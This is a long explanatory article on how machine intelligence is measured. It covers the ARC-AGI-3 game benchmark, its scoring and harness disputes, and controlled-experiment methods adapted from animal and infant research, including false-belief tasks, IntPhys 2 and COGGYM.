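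ARC Prize suspects that developers achieved part of this progress in the way Chollet had warned about, by training models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A model can generate such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. After millions of these, few puzzles are still new to it. During one evaluation, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use this color code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colors. This is good evidence that the training data contained test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination, but it doesn't show how much of the score was due to it.

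### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The instructions to an AI model begin: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They do not explain what the keys do or what counts as winning.

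One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only patches of color. She presses a key to find out which patch moves, and runs into things to find out which colors are walls. She must also find out where to go. If the level ends after one of her moves, she can try to work out what was special about that move and repeat it on the next level. She also has to learn what happens when she meets a guard and how the patrols move. GPT-6 Astra, playing in a setup that let it write programs, dealt with these problems one by one, writing a program for finding its way, another for combat and a third for predicting the patrols. It then wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

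According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games test four abilities: exploring, modeling how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning. The designers took several precautions to make sure that players really have to learn:

- They left out letters, numerals, recognizable objects and conventions such as green for "go".
- They compared the games in pairs. If one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs together, the games were probably too similar.
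- They had a computer press keys at random, up to a million times. Apart from the easy first level, it was not supposed to get anywhere by luck.
- They published only 25 games. The other 110 are harder and work differently, so practice on the public ones helps less.

The games still assume somewhat more than infants know. The designers' list includes gravity, momentum and bouncing, but Spelke and her colleagues reported in 1992 that young infants expect objects to be solid and to move along continuous paths, and do not yet take gravity or inertia into account. The test is not unfair to the adult players on this point, since they all have this knowledge, but the designers exaggerate when they call the games a test of "innate reasoning."

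### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions. If people need *h* actions to complete a level and the machine needs *a*, the machine's score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

and zero if it does not complete the level. The paper *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives the formula in this form. A machine that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count more, because level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game's score is the weighted average, with a ceiling equal to the weighted share of levels completed. The total is the average over all games.

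The following example uses invented numbers for a game with five levels.

| Level and weight | Human actions | Machine actions | Level score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 1.15 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | | 9.1 |

The game's score is 9.1/15, or about 61%. If the machine had matched people on level 2, the average would have been 10.6/15, or 71%, but the ceiling would have reduced it to 10/15, or 67%.

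The human numbers come from paid testers (486, according to the paper) at a center in San Francisco, who were members of the public with no special training. In a 90-minute session, they typically tried about nine games, with one attempt at each and at most 30 minutes per game. They received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, *h* is the median number of actions among those who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. Until April 2026, *h* was the second-best player's number of actions, but ARC Prize changed this because one lucky choice could make the standard too strict.

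ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person solved each game. Most individuals did much worse. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 succeeded. All ten players finished the game r11l, while only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. The average is so far below 100% because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed.

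A perfect score doesn't guarantee human efficiency on every level either, although ARC Prize describes it that way. A machine can score 115% on some levels to make up for a poor result on another. In a game with five levels, it could take twice as many actions as people on the first and still reach 100%.

The count also covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it measures the experience a system needs within a game but not the training it had beforehand. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the count also leaves out computation, so a model can consider thousands of possible moves before each action without losing any points. ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows how much a system can learn from a few interactions, given whatever training and computation it brings to the game. Two systems can get the same score even if only one has practiced on a million similar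 games, although that one is less intelligent by Chollet's definition.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The four leading models that ARC Prize tested at launch all scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The table shows some of the later results on the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. A harness is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every model, while the "provider adapter" uses the memory features that each model's developer designed for it.

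| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 79% comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and the 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure, quoted in another of his posts. The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's results page, which does not name the harness but appears to list each model's best result. With the provider adapter, the benchmark is now saturated, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all score above 97%. Their scores still differ on the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

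With the provider adapter and the most reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had instead expected that machines would need many more actions than people, even when the machines solved the games. Models now tend either to misunderstand a game completely or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

Astra's play is human-level in this sense, but there is little reason to call it human-like. It took notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. The run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

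### The model or the whole system

The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action, though the model can still see its earlier moves and any notes it chose to write. When the record grows too long, the harness also deletes the oldest part. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this loss of information was why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. OpenAI reran the model on the public games with two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model generated only about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company to keep comparisons fair. In September, ARC Prize began publishing results with both harnesses.

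OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI's explanation. Across six levels of reasoning effort, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. With the provider adapter it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even when it did hardly any reasoning before each move. Astra could evidently work out the games, but it had difficulty working them out again and again from its own notes.

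The two scores therefore measure different abilities. The standard harness also tests whether a model can judge what it will need to know later and write it down, an ability that belongs partly to what Burnell and colleagues call metacognition. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage this, but the human testers did not have to, because they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The provider adapter is closer to the conditions under which they played, so its 99.9% is probably the fairer figure to compare with human performance. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparison with earlier models, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% also came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for basing its announcement of an AGI era on the higher score.

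Other harnesses give a model much more than a memory. Researchers at Duke University built one for ARC-AGI-3 with access to three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, tr87, but in bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as proof that such aids do not carry over to unfamiliar games, but bp35 is also among the hardest games for people, which weakens the comparison. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema, which makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test them against what happens and use the program to plan. In July, it reached 99% on the public games with models that did poorly without it. Part of this score came from running a stronger model on every game that had scored below 80 and keeping the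 better result.

Small models can also do well with enough engineering around them. In the 2026 contest, entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open Chinese model compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The system recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files while it played, and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none of them decisive. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that another team, Tufa Labs, won the contest with 72.56%. The same team had won a trial contest in 2025 with 12.58%.

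People use whole AI systems rather than bare models, which supports DeepMind's choice to test a system together with its built-in tools. But some tools, like the search engine in Burnell and colleagues' history test, do what the examiner wants to measure.

Chollet's formula suggests a way to decide which tools to allow. A harness designed for these games contains knowledge about them, so it belongs to *P*, the knowledge the system started with, and should lower the system's measured intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly says that the test should not measure how much human intelligence went into a special-purpose system. Keeping a model's reasoning and summarizing old text are different, because OpenAI's products do both whatever the task. A tester could accept any harness that its makers finished before they saw the test and also use for everything else. The provider adapter would come close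 to passing this rule, but Schema and the contest entries would not.

Another difference is that a person sees the screen as a colored picture, while a model using the official software receives it as 4,096 numbers in text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend mainly on perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* rejects this because the Duke harness succeeded with the same numbers. But that harness let the model write programs to process the grid, which may have helped it perceive as well as plan.

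### Games made for people

ARC Prize's designers invented games that resemble no others. In *AI GameStore* (2026), Lance Ying, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues instead propose using games that people already play. They suggest that the best test of human-like general intelligence is how well a machine can learn any game that people might design for one another, compared with human players with the same experience and time. They reason that people invent games to exercise the abilities they care about, so a large and varied collection should cover much of what human minds can do. As a first step, they used language models, with human supervision, to make simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam. The best models they tested in early 2026 scored less than a tenth of the human average on most of these games.

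*VISTA* describes a simpler scoring method than ARC Prize's. An examiner divides the machine's points in each game by the median human player's and multiplies by 100, so a machine that gets 100 points when the median person gets 400 scores 25. This also works for games that have no end or no single way to win. But a machine might get fifty times as many points as people in a game that rewards fast, tireless repetition. A few such games could hide failures in the others unless the examiner limits the score per game.

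The main weakness is that familiar games do not control for prior knowledge. People know from experience that coins are worth collecting and spikes are dangerous, and models have read a great deal about games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only the images on the screen, though it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *FireRed* is more than twenty years old and has many detailed guides online. The model also won a round of *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after its training data ended. This is better evidence of learning, but the game is a sequel, and the model could have known the first one well. New versions of popular games have the same problem to a lesser degree. They sample human abilities more broadly than ARC Prize's games do, but they make it harder to tell how much of a good score comes from learning during the test.

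### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove a system had this ability, and it repeated the point in September, when GPT-6 Astra saturated it. ARC Prize explains that the test's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Much of what people learn is less orderly. Someone who starts a new job, for example, has to deal with colleagues who change their minds, conflicting goals, and mistakes that come to light months later.

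Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. Many ordinary people can learn everything the games require in twenty minutes, so a machine that scores 0.5% clearly lacks some ability that people have. A machine that scores 100% has shown only that it has that ability, at least in games of this type. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that a definition so closely tied to one class of puzzle may end up measuring an aptitude for those puzzles. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, was pleased to see Astra build them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he writes that it is unknown how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

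ARC Prize is now considering how its next tests could evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). Both are important, but testing them would be very different. ARC Prize could give members of the public a colored-grid puzzle and find that some people in each group of ten solved it within half an hour. Few members of the public could design a better AI system, however long they had, so a machine's failure to do so would not show that it lacks ordinary human intelligence.

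## Using controlled experiments to tell an ability from a shortcut

In 1904 a German horse named Clever Hans was famous for doing arithmetic, reading clocks and identifying composers by tapping his hoof. An official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine, partly because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and he failed when he could not see the questioner's face. He had been watching for tiny changes in the questioner's expression that showed him when to stop tapping. Pfungst could not suppress these changes in his own face even when he tried. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

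Using a questioner who does not know the answer is a control condition, a version of the task that removes one possible cause of success and leaves the rest alone. If Hans could add, he would do equally well whether or not the questioner knew the answer, but if he was reading the questioner's face, he would do much worse when the questioner did not know it. Experimenters call the second explanation an alternative hypothesis, and they look for conditions in which the two explanations predict different results.

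People who study animals and infants have had to become good at telling an ability from a shortcut because their subjects cannot explain how they reached an answer. Language models can explain their answers, but the explanation may not describe what actually produced them. Benchmarks can also contain accidental cues. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, a 2024 paper, reports that simple features predict the answers to benchmark questions, so a model might score well by using them.

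### Five principles from animal research

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that people who test language models adopt five principles from research on animal cognition.

1. Look for other explanations and test them. In a study from 1967, chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to pick the matching one from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further controls showed that they had not learned to match. They had memorized 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which case.
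2. Vary the materials. Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace wanted to know whether macaques could tell how many items a picture contained. If all items are the same size, more items cover a larger area. If the total area stays the same, more items means smaller ones. The experimenters needed seven sets of pictures to rule out such cues.
3. Study the errors. Two subjects with the same score may fail on different items, and the pattern can help to predict where each will fail next.
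4. Separate behavior from its mechanism. Adult meerkats give young pups injured prey and do so less as the pups grow up. Biologists call this "functional" teaching, which leaves open whether the adults have any idea of what the pups know.
5. Give the subject a fair chance. A fish that cannot ride a bicycle may still be good at learning.

Animal researchers also follow Morgan's canon, the rule against explaining behavior by a higher mental ability when a lower one would do. Rane and colleagues recommend it for language models too, but what counts as a simple explanation is different for a model. They describe an experiment in which pigeons memorized the answers when there were only 24 pictures, but learned the general matching rule when there were up to 768. A language model can memorize far more than a pigeon, so a tester can't assume that a few hundred varied questions will make memorizing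 impractical.

The paper applies its principles to a test of transitive inference, which means concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Rats and wasps have passed versions of this test. The paper tests GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Version of the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three items, A compared with C | 100% |
| Animal names, listed correctly from largest to smallest | 97% |
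| Random strings of characters | 92% |
| Animal names in reverse order, so that small animals count as bigger | 78% |
| Unrelated words, with no order stated | 40% |

In the last version, GPT-4o was given pairs of words, chose one word from each pair and was told whether it was correct. The seven words had a hidden order, and the model received only neighboring pairs, ten times each. It learned these within three to five trials. But when it had to choose between words that had not been paired before, such as the second and the sixth, it did no better than chance. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks transitive inference that works across contexts.

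The fall from 97% to 78% is good evidence that the model relied partly on what it knew about animals. The fall to 40% is harder to interpret, because the last version both removes the words that state an order and replaces a single question with a long series of trials. The model also had to guess that an order existed. The experiment did not include people, so it does not show how many would have guessed this. A further version could have kept the long series but told the model that the words were ranked.

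### Mitchell's case for borrowing these methods

In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast interview, Mitchell says that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate methods to measure it. She proposes adapting the methods that psychologists use to study babies and animals. She made the same case to AI researchers in a December 2025 invited talk, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, and her recent papers include an article on the subject in *AI Magazine*.

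Her six principles overlap with those of Rane and colleagues. She adds that testers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities where there are none, as when people mistake a terrified monkey's expression for a smile. She also wants researchers to publish negative results and repeat each other's experiments instead of always building harder benchmarks.

One of her examples is a dispute about whether babies prefer helpful characters. In an experiment published in 2007, infants watched a wooden circle with eyes struggle up a hill. A triangle pushed it up, or a square pushed it down. The infants then nearly always reached for the helper. In 2012, another group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top. They added bouncing at the bottom of the hill and found that the infants' choices depended on the bouncing rather than the helping. The original study's first author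 replied in 2015 that the 2012 puppet shows had made the circle's goal unclear. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the experiment and found no significant preference for the helper.

That took 17 years. AI companies replace their models within months, so a model would be replaced before a similar dispute about it was settled. Benchmark designers therefore need to think of the alternative explanations in advance and include controls for them.

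Mitchell's group gave the models o3, Claude and Gemini simplified versions of Chollet's grid puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the answer. When people drew the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with only about 70% for the models. A score based on the grids alone would have missed this difference. Some of the models' other rules relied on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colors in their version of the puzzles. Mitchell reports that the models' stated rules almost always fitted the grids they drew, even when both were wrong. This makes it more likely that the rules played a part in producing the grids, although a model could state a rule that had nothing to do with how it got its answer.

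### The false-belief task, step by step

The puzzle of Sam and the ball is a version of the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use to test theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and want. Sam must wrongly believe that the ball is still in the red box, because otherwise a child could answer correctly by naming the ball's actual location, without thinking about Sam. Examiners usually also ask where the ball was at first and where it is now. A child who gets these wrong has not followed the story, so examiners can't use the child's answer about Sam to judge theory of mind.

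"The red box" is the right answer, but several simple rules also produce it. The table shows what three of these rules predict in four versions of the story. In each version, the ball starts in the red box.

| Version | Right answer | Rule 1: name the first box | Rule 2: name the empty box | Rule 3: name the box where Sam last saw the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam is away when Ben moves the ball to the blue box | Red | Red | Red | Red |
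| Sam stays and watches the move | Blue | Red | Red | Blue |
| While Sam is away, Ben moves the ball to the blue box and back again | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| Sam is away, but Ben phones to say that the ball is now in the blue box | Blue | Red | Red | Red |

The standard story, in the first row, cannot distinguish any of these rules from real understanding. The four versions together rule out every rule, because even the best one fails when Ben phones. A programmer could add a rule for phone calls, but the examiner could then make the boxes glass or have Ben lie. A system that handled all such changes, including ones its makers had not foreseen, would no longer be using a shortcut in any useful sense. Rane and colleagues would call this ability a "functional theory of mind" until there was evidence about the mechanism behind it.

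In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the latest language models passed false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of the original stories, Sam reads the label on a bag of popcorn, which says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, so Sam should expect chocolate. In one of Ullman's versions, the bag is transparent and Sam can see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate.

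This showed that the model's success on the original story was not good evidence of theory of mind, but it did not show exactly what the model lacked. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-container story in small steps, each meant to test one explanation of the failure. The results suggest that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. A model could have this gap in common sense about seeing even if it reasoned well about beliefs.

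The July 2026 review *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later work in which GPT-4 reached human level on false-belief tasks and exceeded it on tests of irony and other non-literal language. The review warns that GPT-4 had probably seen the published tasks in training. It also reports that GPT-4 sometimes failed reworded versions of a harder task, which asks what one person thinks another believes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results don't establish how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do on altered stories. Ullman's stories have been public for more than three years, so an examiner would need new ones with the same controls.

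### Surprise as an answer

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method. They show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes. If babies look longer at the impossible event, the psychologists infer that it surprised them because they expected the ball to still be there. The two events have to be as similar as possible in every other way, since babies also look longer at things that are brighter or move more.

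*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) turned this method into a benchmark for machines. It tests four expectations: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths, and do not pass through each other. The 1,416 videos are realistic computer animations in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos contain a brick obstacle and two do not, and in each pair the ball changes course in one video and rolls straight on in the other. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, and changing course is possible only with it. A system that rates one kind of motion as odd whether or not there is a brick will therefore be right half the time, no better than guessing.

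The benchmark measures a machine's surprise in two ways. If the machine is a chatbot that accepts video, the examiner asks it whether the events are plausible. A video-prediction model, such as Meta's V-JEPA or V-JEPA 2, sees part of a clip and predicts what comes next. The examiner measures how far the prediction is from what actually happens, and a larger error counts as greater surprise. Both V-JEPA models predict a compressed description of the video instead of its individual pixels.

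| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, overall | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 96.4% | 92.4% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | | 53.8% | 53.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. The scores for people and machines are not strictly comparable. The human score uses the majority answer of three raters per video, which hides individual mistakes. If each rater is right 88.5% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 96.3% of the time. The machines' overall score is the best of several runs with different settings, which favors them. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between people and machines.

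V-JEPA scored 98.3% on simple scenes but only 53.8% on the new videos, which shows that a high score on simple scenes can be weak evidence of an ability. But objects also stay hidden for longer in the new videos, so the test requires more short-term memory. Part of the drop may be due to a failure to remember the ball rather than a lack of expectations about it.

Research models have made little progress on the benchmark since then. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.3% for a new model that compares two matched videos and picks the likelier one. Its table of competitors leaves out V-JEPA 2, which had scored slightly higher a year earlier. Neither result covers the leading general models of late 2026.

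Prediction error is also a doubtful measure of surprise about physics. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with animations of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The sphere then either stops at the height of the platform or continues to fall.

| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
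| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

On average, V-JEPA 2 made larger errors when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. This made the model seem to understand physics in the tests over the opening, where stopping was impossible. But it also made larger errors when the sphere stopped at the platform than when it passed through, which was the impossible event. Testing only the opening would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion. The researchers also tried counting any error above a fixed limit as surprise. This method was correct 80.7% of the time over the opening but only 27.1% over the platform, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events.

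Looking times have a similar weakness, because a baby may stare at an event for reasons that have nothing to do with physics. To fix either problem, the experimenter has to include the same motion in some conditions where it is possible and in others where it is impossible.

Chatbots that describe videos in words make a different mistake, which is to report what usually happens instead of what the video shows. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on matched pairs of short clips. In one clip, dominoes fall although the ball has not touched them, and GPT-4o invented a transfer of energy to explain it. In another, the ball misses and the dominoes stay up, but GPT-4o described the expected collision. A model gets credit only if it judges both clips in a pair correctly, so one that always gives the expected answer gets zero, and one that guesses at random gets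 about 25%. GPT-4o got 31% and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 33%. Both models are old now, but the scoring rule would be just as useful with new ones.

### Competence and performance

Zhao and colleagues also gave a single frame to a third model, VideoLLaMA3, and asked where the ball was. It correctly reported the gap between the ball and the dominoes, although it had described a collision when given the video. The model could evidently detect the gap but did not use this information when describing the video.

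Psychologists distinguish between competence, the ability itself, and performance, what the subject does in a particular test. A subject can have an ability and still fail a test of it. Jean Piaget observed that babies younger than about nine months do not search for a toy under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not know it is still there. Many later researchers disagree, because searching also requires a baby to remember the toy and coordinate several movements. In looking-time experiments, which don't require reaching or lifting a cloth, five-month-old babies seem to expect hidden objects to persist.

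Machines, too, can fail a test even when they have the ability it is meant to measure. Mitchell cites a study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank in which small language models did badly when asked which sentences were grammatical. But the models assigned higher probabilities to the grammatical sentences, so they had the knowledge and could not express it in that format. Mitchell's own group found that o3, Claude and Gemini sometimes stated the right rule for a puzzle shown as a picture but gave a wrong answer because they misjudged the size of the grid.

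The same may be true of the video models. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes small programs trained to judge IntPhys 2 videos from a video model's internal activity. The best one scored 78.4 with V-JEPA 2. Its score fell by 23.5 points when the frames were shuffled and by 60.8 points when there was only one frame, so it was using information about how the scene changed over time. This suggests that the model contains more relevant information than its prediction errors reveal. However, the program's score is not comparable with V-JEPA 2's 57.5%, because the program learned from labeled examples and could have learned some of the physics itself.

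Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, describe two ways of underrating a machine: overlooking irrelevant obstacles such as these, and dismissing a method as fake merely because people do not use it. Anyone who has Clever Hans in mind could easily make the second mistake. Hans's method was a shortcut because it failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and it would have been a shortcut even if people used it too. If a strange method keeps working when the wording, objects and setting change, the machine has an ability, though not a human-like one.

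A developer could also misuse this distinction by blaming any failure on awkward wording and claiming that the model had the ability all along. The examiner should therefore test that explanation. In the story of the transparent bag, the model may fail because it doesn't infer from "transparent" that Sam can see what is inside. The examiner can add a sentence saying that Sam looks through the plastic and recognizes the contents. If the model now answers correctly, it probably lacked only that inference. If it still answers "chocolate", something else caused the failure. Because the added sentence could give away the answer, the examiner should also include stories in which Sam recognizes the contents but somebody secretly replaces them afterwards.

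People should get the same help as the machine. Bordes and colleagues first showed their human raters ten possible videos to get them used to the animation. The chatbots could not take in that many videos at once, so the researchers gave them more detailed instructions and tried several wordings. This was a reasonable attempt at equal treatment, which is hard to achieve when people and machines need different kinds of help. A fair procedure gives both practice questions, checks that they understand the task, and uses more than one wording.

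The score without help also matters for a claim of human-level intelligence. People at work rarely get a question in the ideal format, and an assistant that understands a customer's beliefs only after someone has explained what "transparent" means is not yet doing as well as a person. The examiner should report scores with and without help. If help raises the machine's score by 30 points and the human score by 2, the machine has the ability but uses it less reliably than people do.

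Even a well-controlled experiment can mislead if it uses only one kind of task. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) recommends looking for converging evidence, meaning the same result from tasks that differ in their materials and measures. For theory of mind, an examiner could use written stories, silent films, and a game that the machine can win only by using something the other player does not know. Rule 3 in the table might let a machine answer correctly on many of the stories, but it would help little in the game if the other player had learned things by listening.

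## Comparing a machine's pattern of answers with people's

The question of where Sam thinks the ball is has a right answer, but many everyday judgments do not. Suppose Ann trips over a bag that Ben left in a shop aisle and breaks a vase. People will disagree about how much she is to blame, but most will blame her more if she was running than if she was walking. An experimenter can change such details one at a time, record how people's judgments shift, and see whether a machine's judgments shift in the same way. This test of whether the machine is human-like requires people's answers instead of an answer key.

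### Answer keys that people disagree with

Many benchmarks have an answer key even for questions of this kind. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) examined nine of them, on subjects such as irony, dark humor, moral permissibility and theory of mind. The researchers took 30 questions from each benchmark and recruited 117 people online. Participants rated each possible answer from 0 to 100, then rated their confidence in that judgment.

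On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest, at 88%, on simple ethical questions. It was lowest, at 45%, on a benchmark about whether remarks are supportive, where guessing would give 50%. One of the remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Participants gave it an average rating of 69, where 100 means definitely supportive. The official answer is "unsupportive", so a model that agreed with most people would be marked wrong.

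The study collected 2,685 answers to 270 questions. These are enough to show that the keys are a poor standard for human-likeness, but about ten answers per question is too few to show how opinions on a single question are spread. Some of the disagreement may also come from unclear questions. "Supportive", for instance, can mean kind to somebody or in favor of something. Ying and colleagues warn designers to separate such confusion from disagreement about ambiguous evidence, such as a blurred picture, because only disagreement about the evidence shows how people interpret what they see.

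Their most basic recommendation is to take the standard answers from people, in samples large enough for the results to replicate. They also want designers to record the full spread of answers, not only the majority's choice, and to let each participant give a graded answer. Graded answers help distinguish disagreement from uncertainty. For example, some people see the dress in a famous photograph as blue and black, others see it as white and gold, and nearly everyone is certain. If an examiner records only one choice per person, the result looks the same as if everybody had been unsure.

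The other two recommendations are about the tasks. Designers should start from a theory of the ability and its parts. Many theory-of-mind benchmarks consist only of false-belief stories like the one about Sam, whereas a 2020 review found 220 tasks and measures that psychologists had used with young children. Designers should also use richer situations that require combining several abilities, and keep the ambiguous questions they would usually discard.

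### One format for 258 experiments

Psychologists have collected graded answers from people for decades, but each laboratory stores its experiments in its own way. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes these experiments usable for testing machines. More than 30 laboratories contributed 258 experiments from 100 published papers. All concern commonsense reasoning, such as judging who caused an accident, what a speaker meant or where a ball will roll. Of the experiments, 91 use text alone, 82 include images and 85 include videos.

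An AI agent first translates each experiment into a common format called Experiment Markup Language. Each file contains the instructions, the pictures or stories, the questions, the possible responses and the original participants' answers. A researcher compares this version with the original and sends corrections to the agent until the two match, which takes about an hour per experiment. The team also asked the original authors whether any remaining difference could change how people answer.

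Software then turns the same files into a web page for people and a prompt for models, so both get the same instructions and choices. The prompt tells the model that it is a participant in a cognitive science experiment. Wu and colleagues tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, asking each one every question ten times. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out too late to be included.

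### Two measures of agreement

The main measure is *R*², the square of the correlation between people's average answers and the machine's. The table gives invented ratings of Ann's blame, from 0 to 100, in four versions of the story.

| Version | People | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann walks, bag hidden from view | 20 | 30 | 45 | 70 |
| Ann walks, bag in plain view | 40 | 30 | 45 | 70 |
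| Ann runs, bag hidden from view | 60 | 70 | 55 | 30 |
| Ann runs, bag in plain view | 80 | 70 | 55 | 30 |

To calculate *R*² for machine A, the examiner subtracts the overall average of 50 from every rating. This leaves −30, −10, 10 and 30 for people and −20, −20, 20 and 20 for the machine. Multiplying the pairs and adding them up gives 600 + 200 + 200 + 600 = 1,600. The squares add up to 2,000 for people and 1,600 for the machine, so

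*R*² = 1,600² / (2,000 × 1,600) = 0.8

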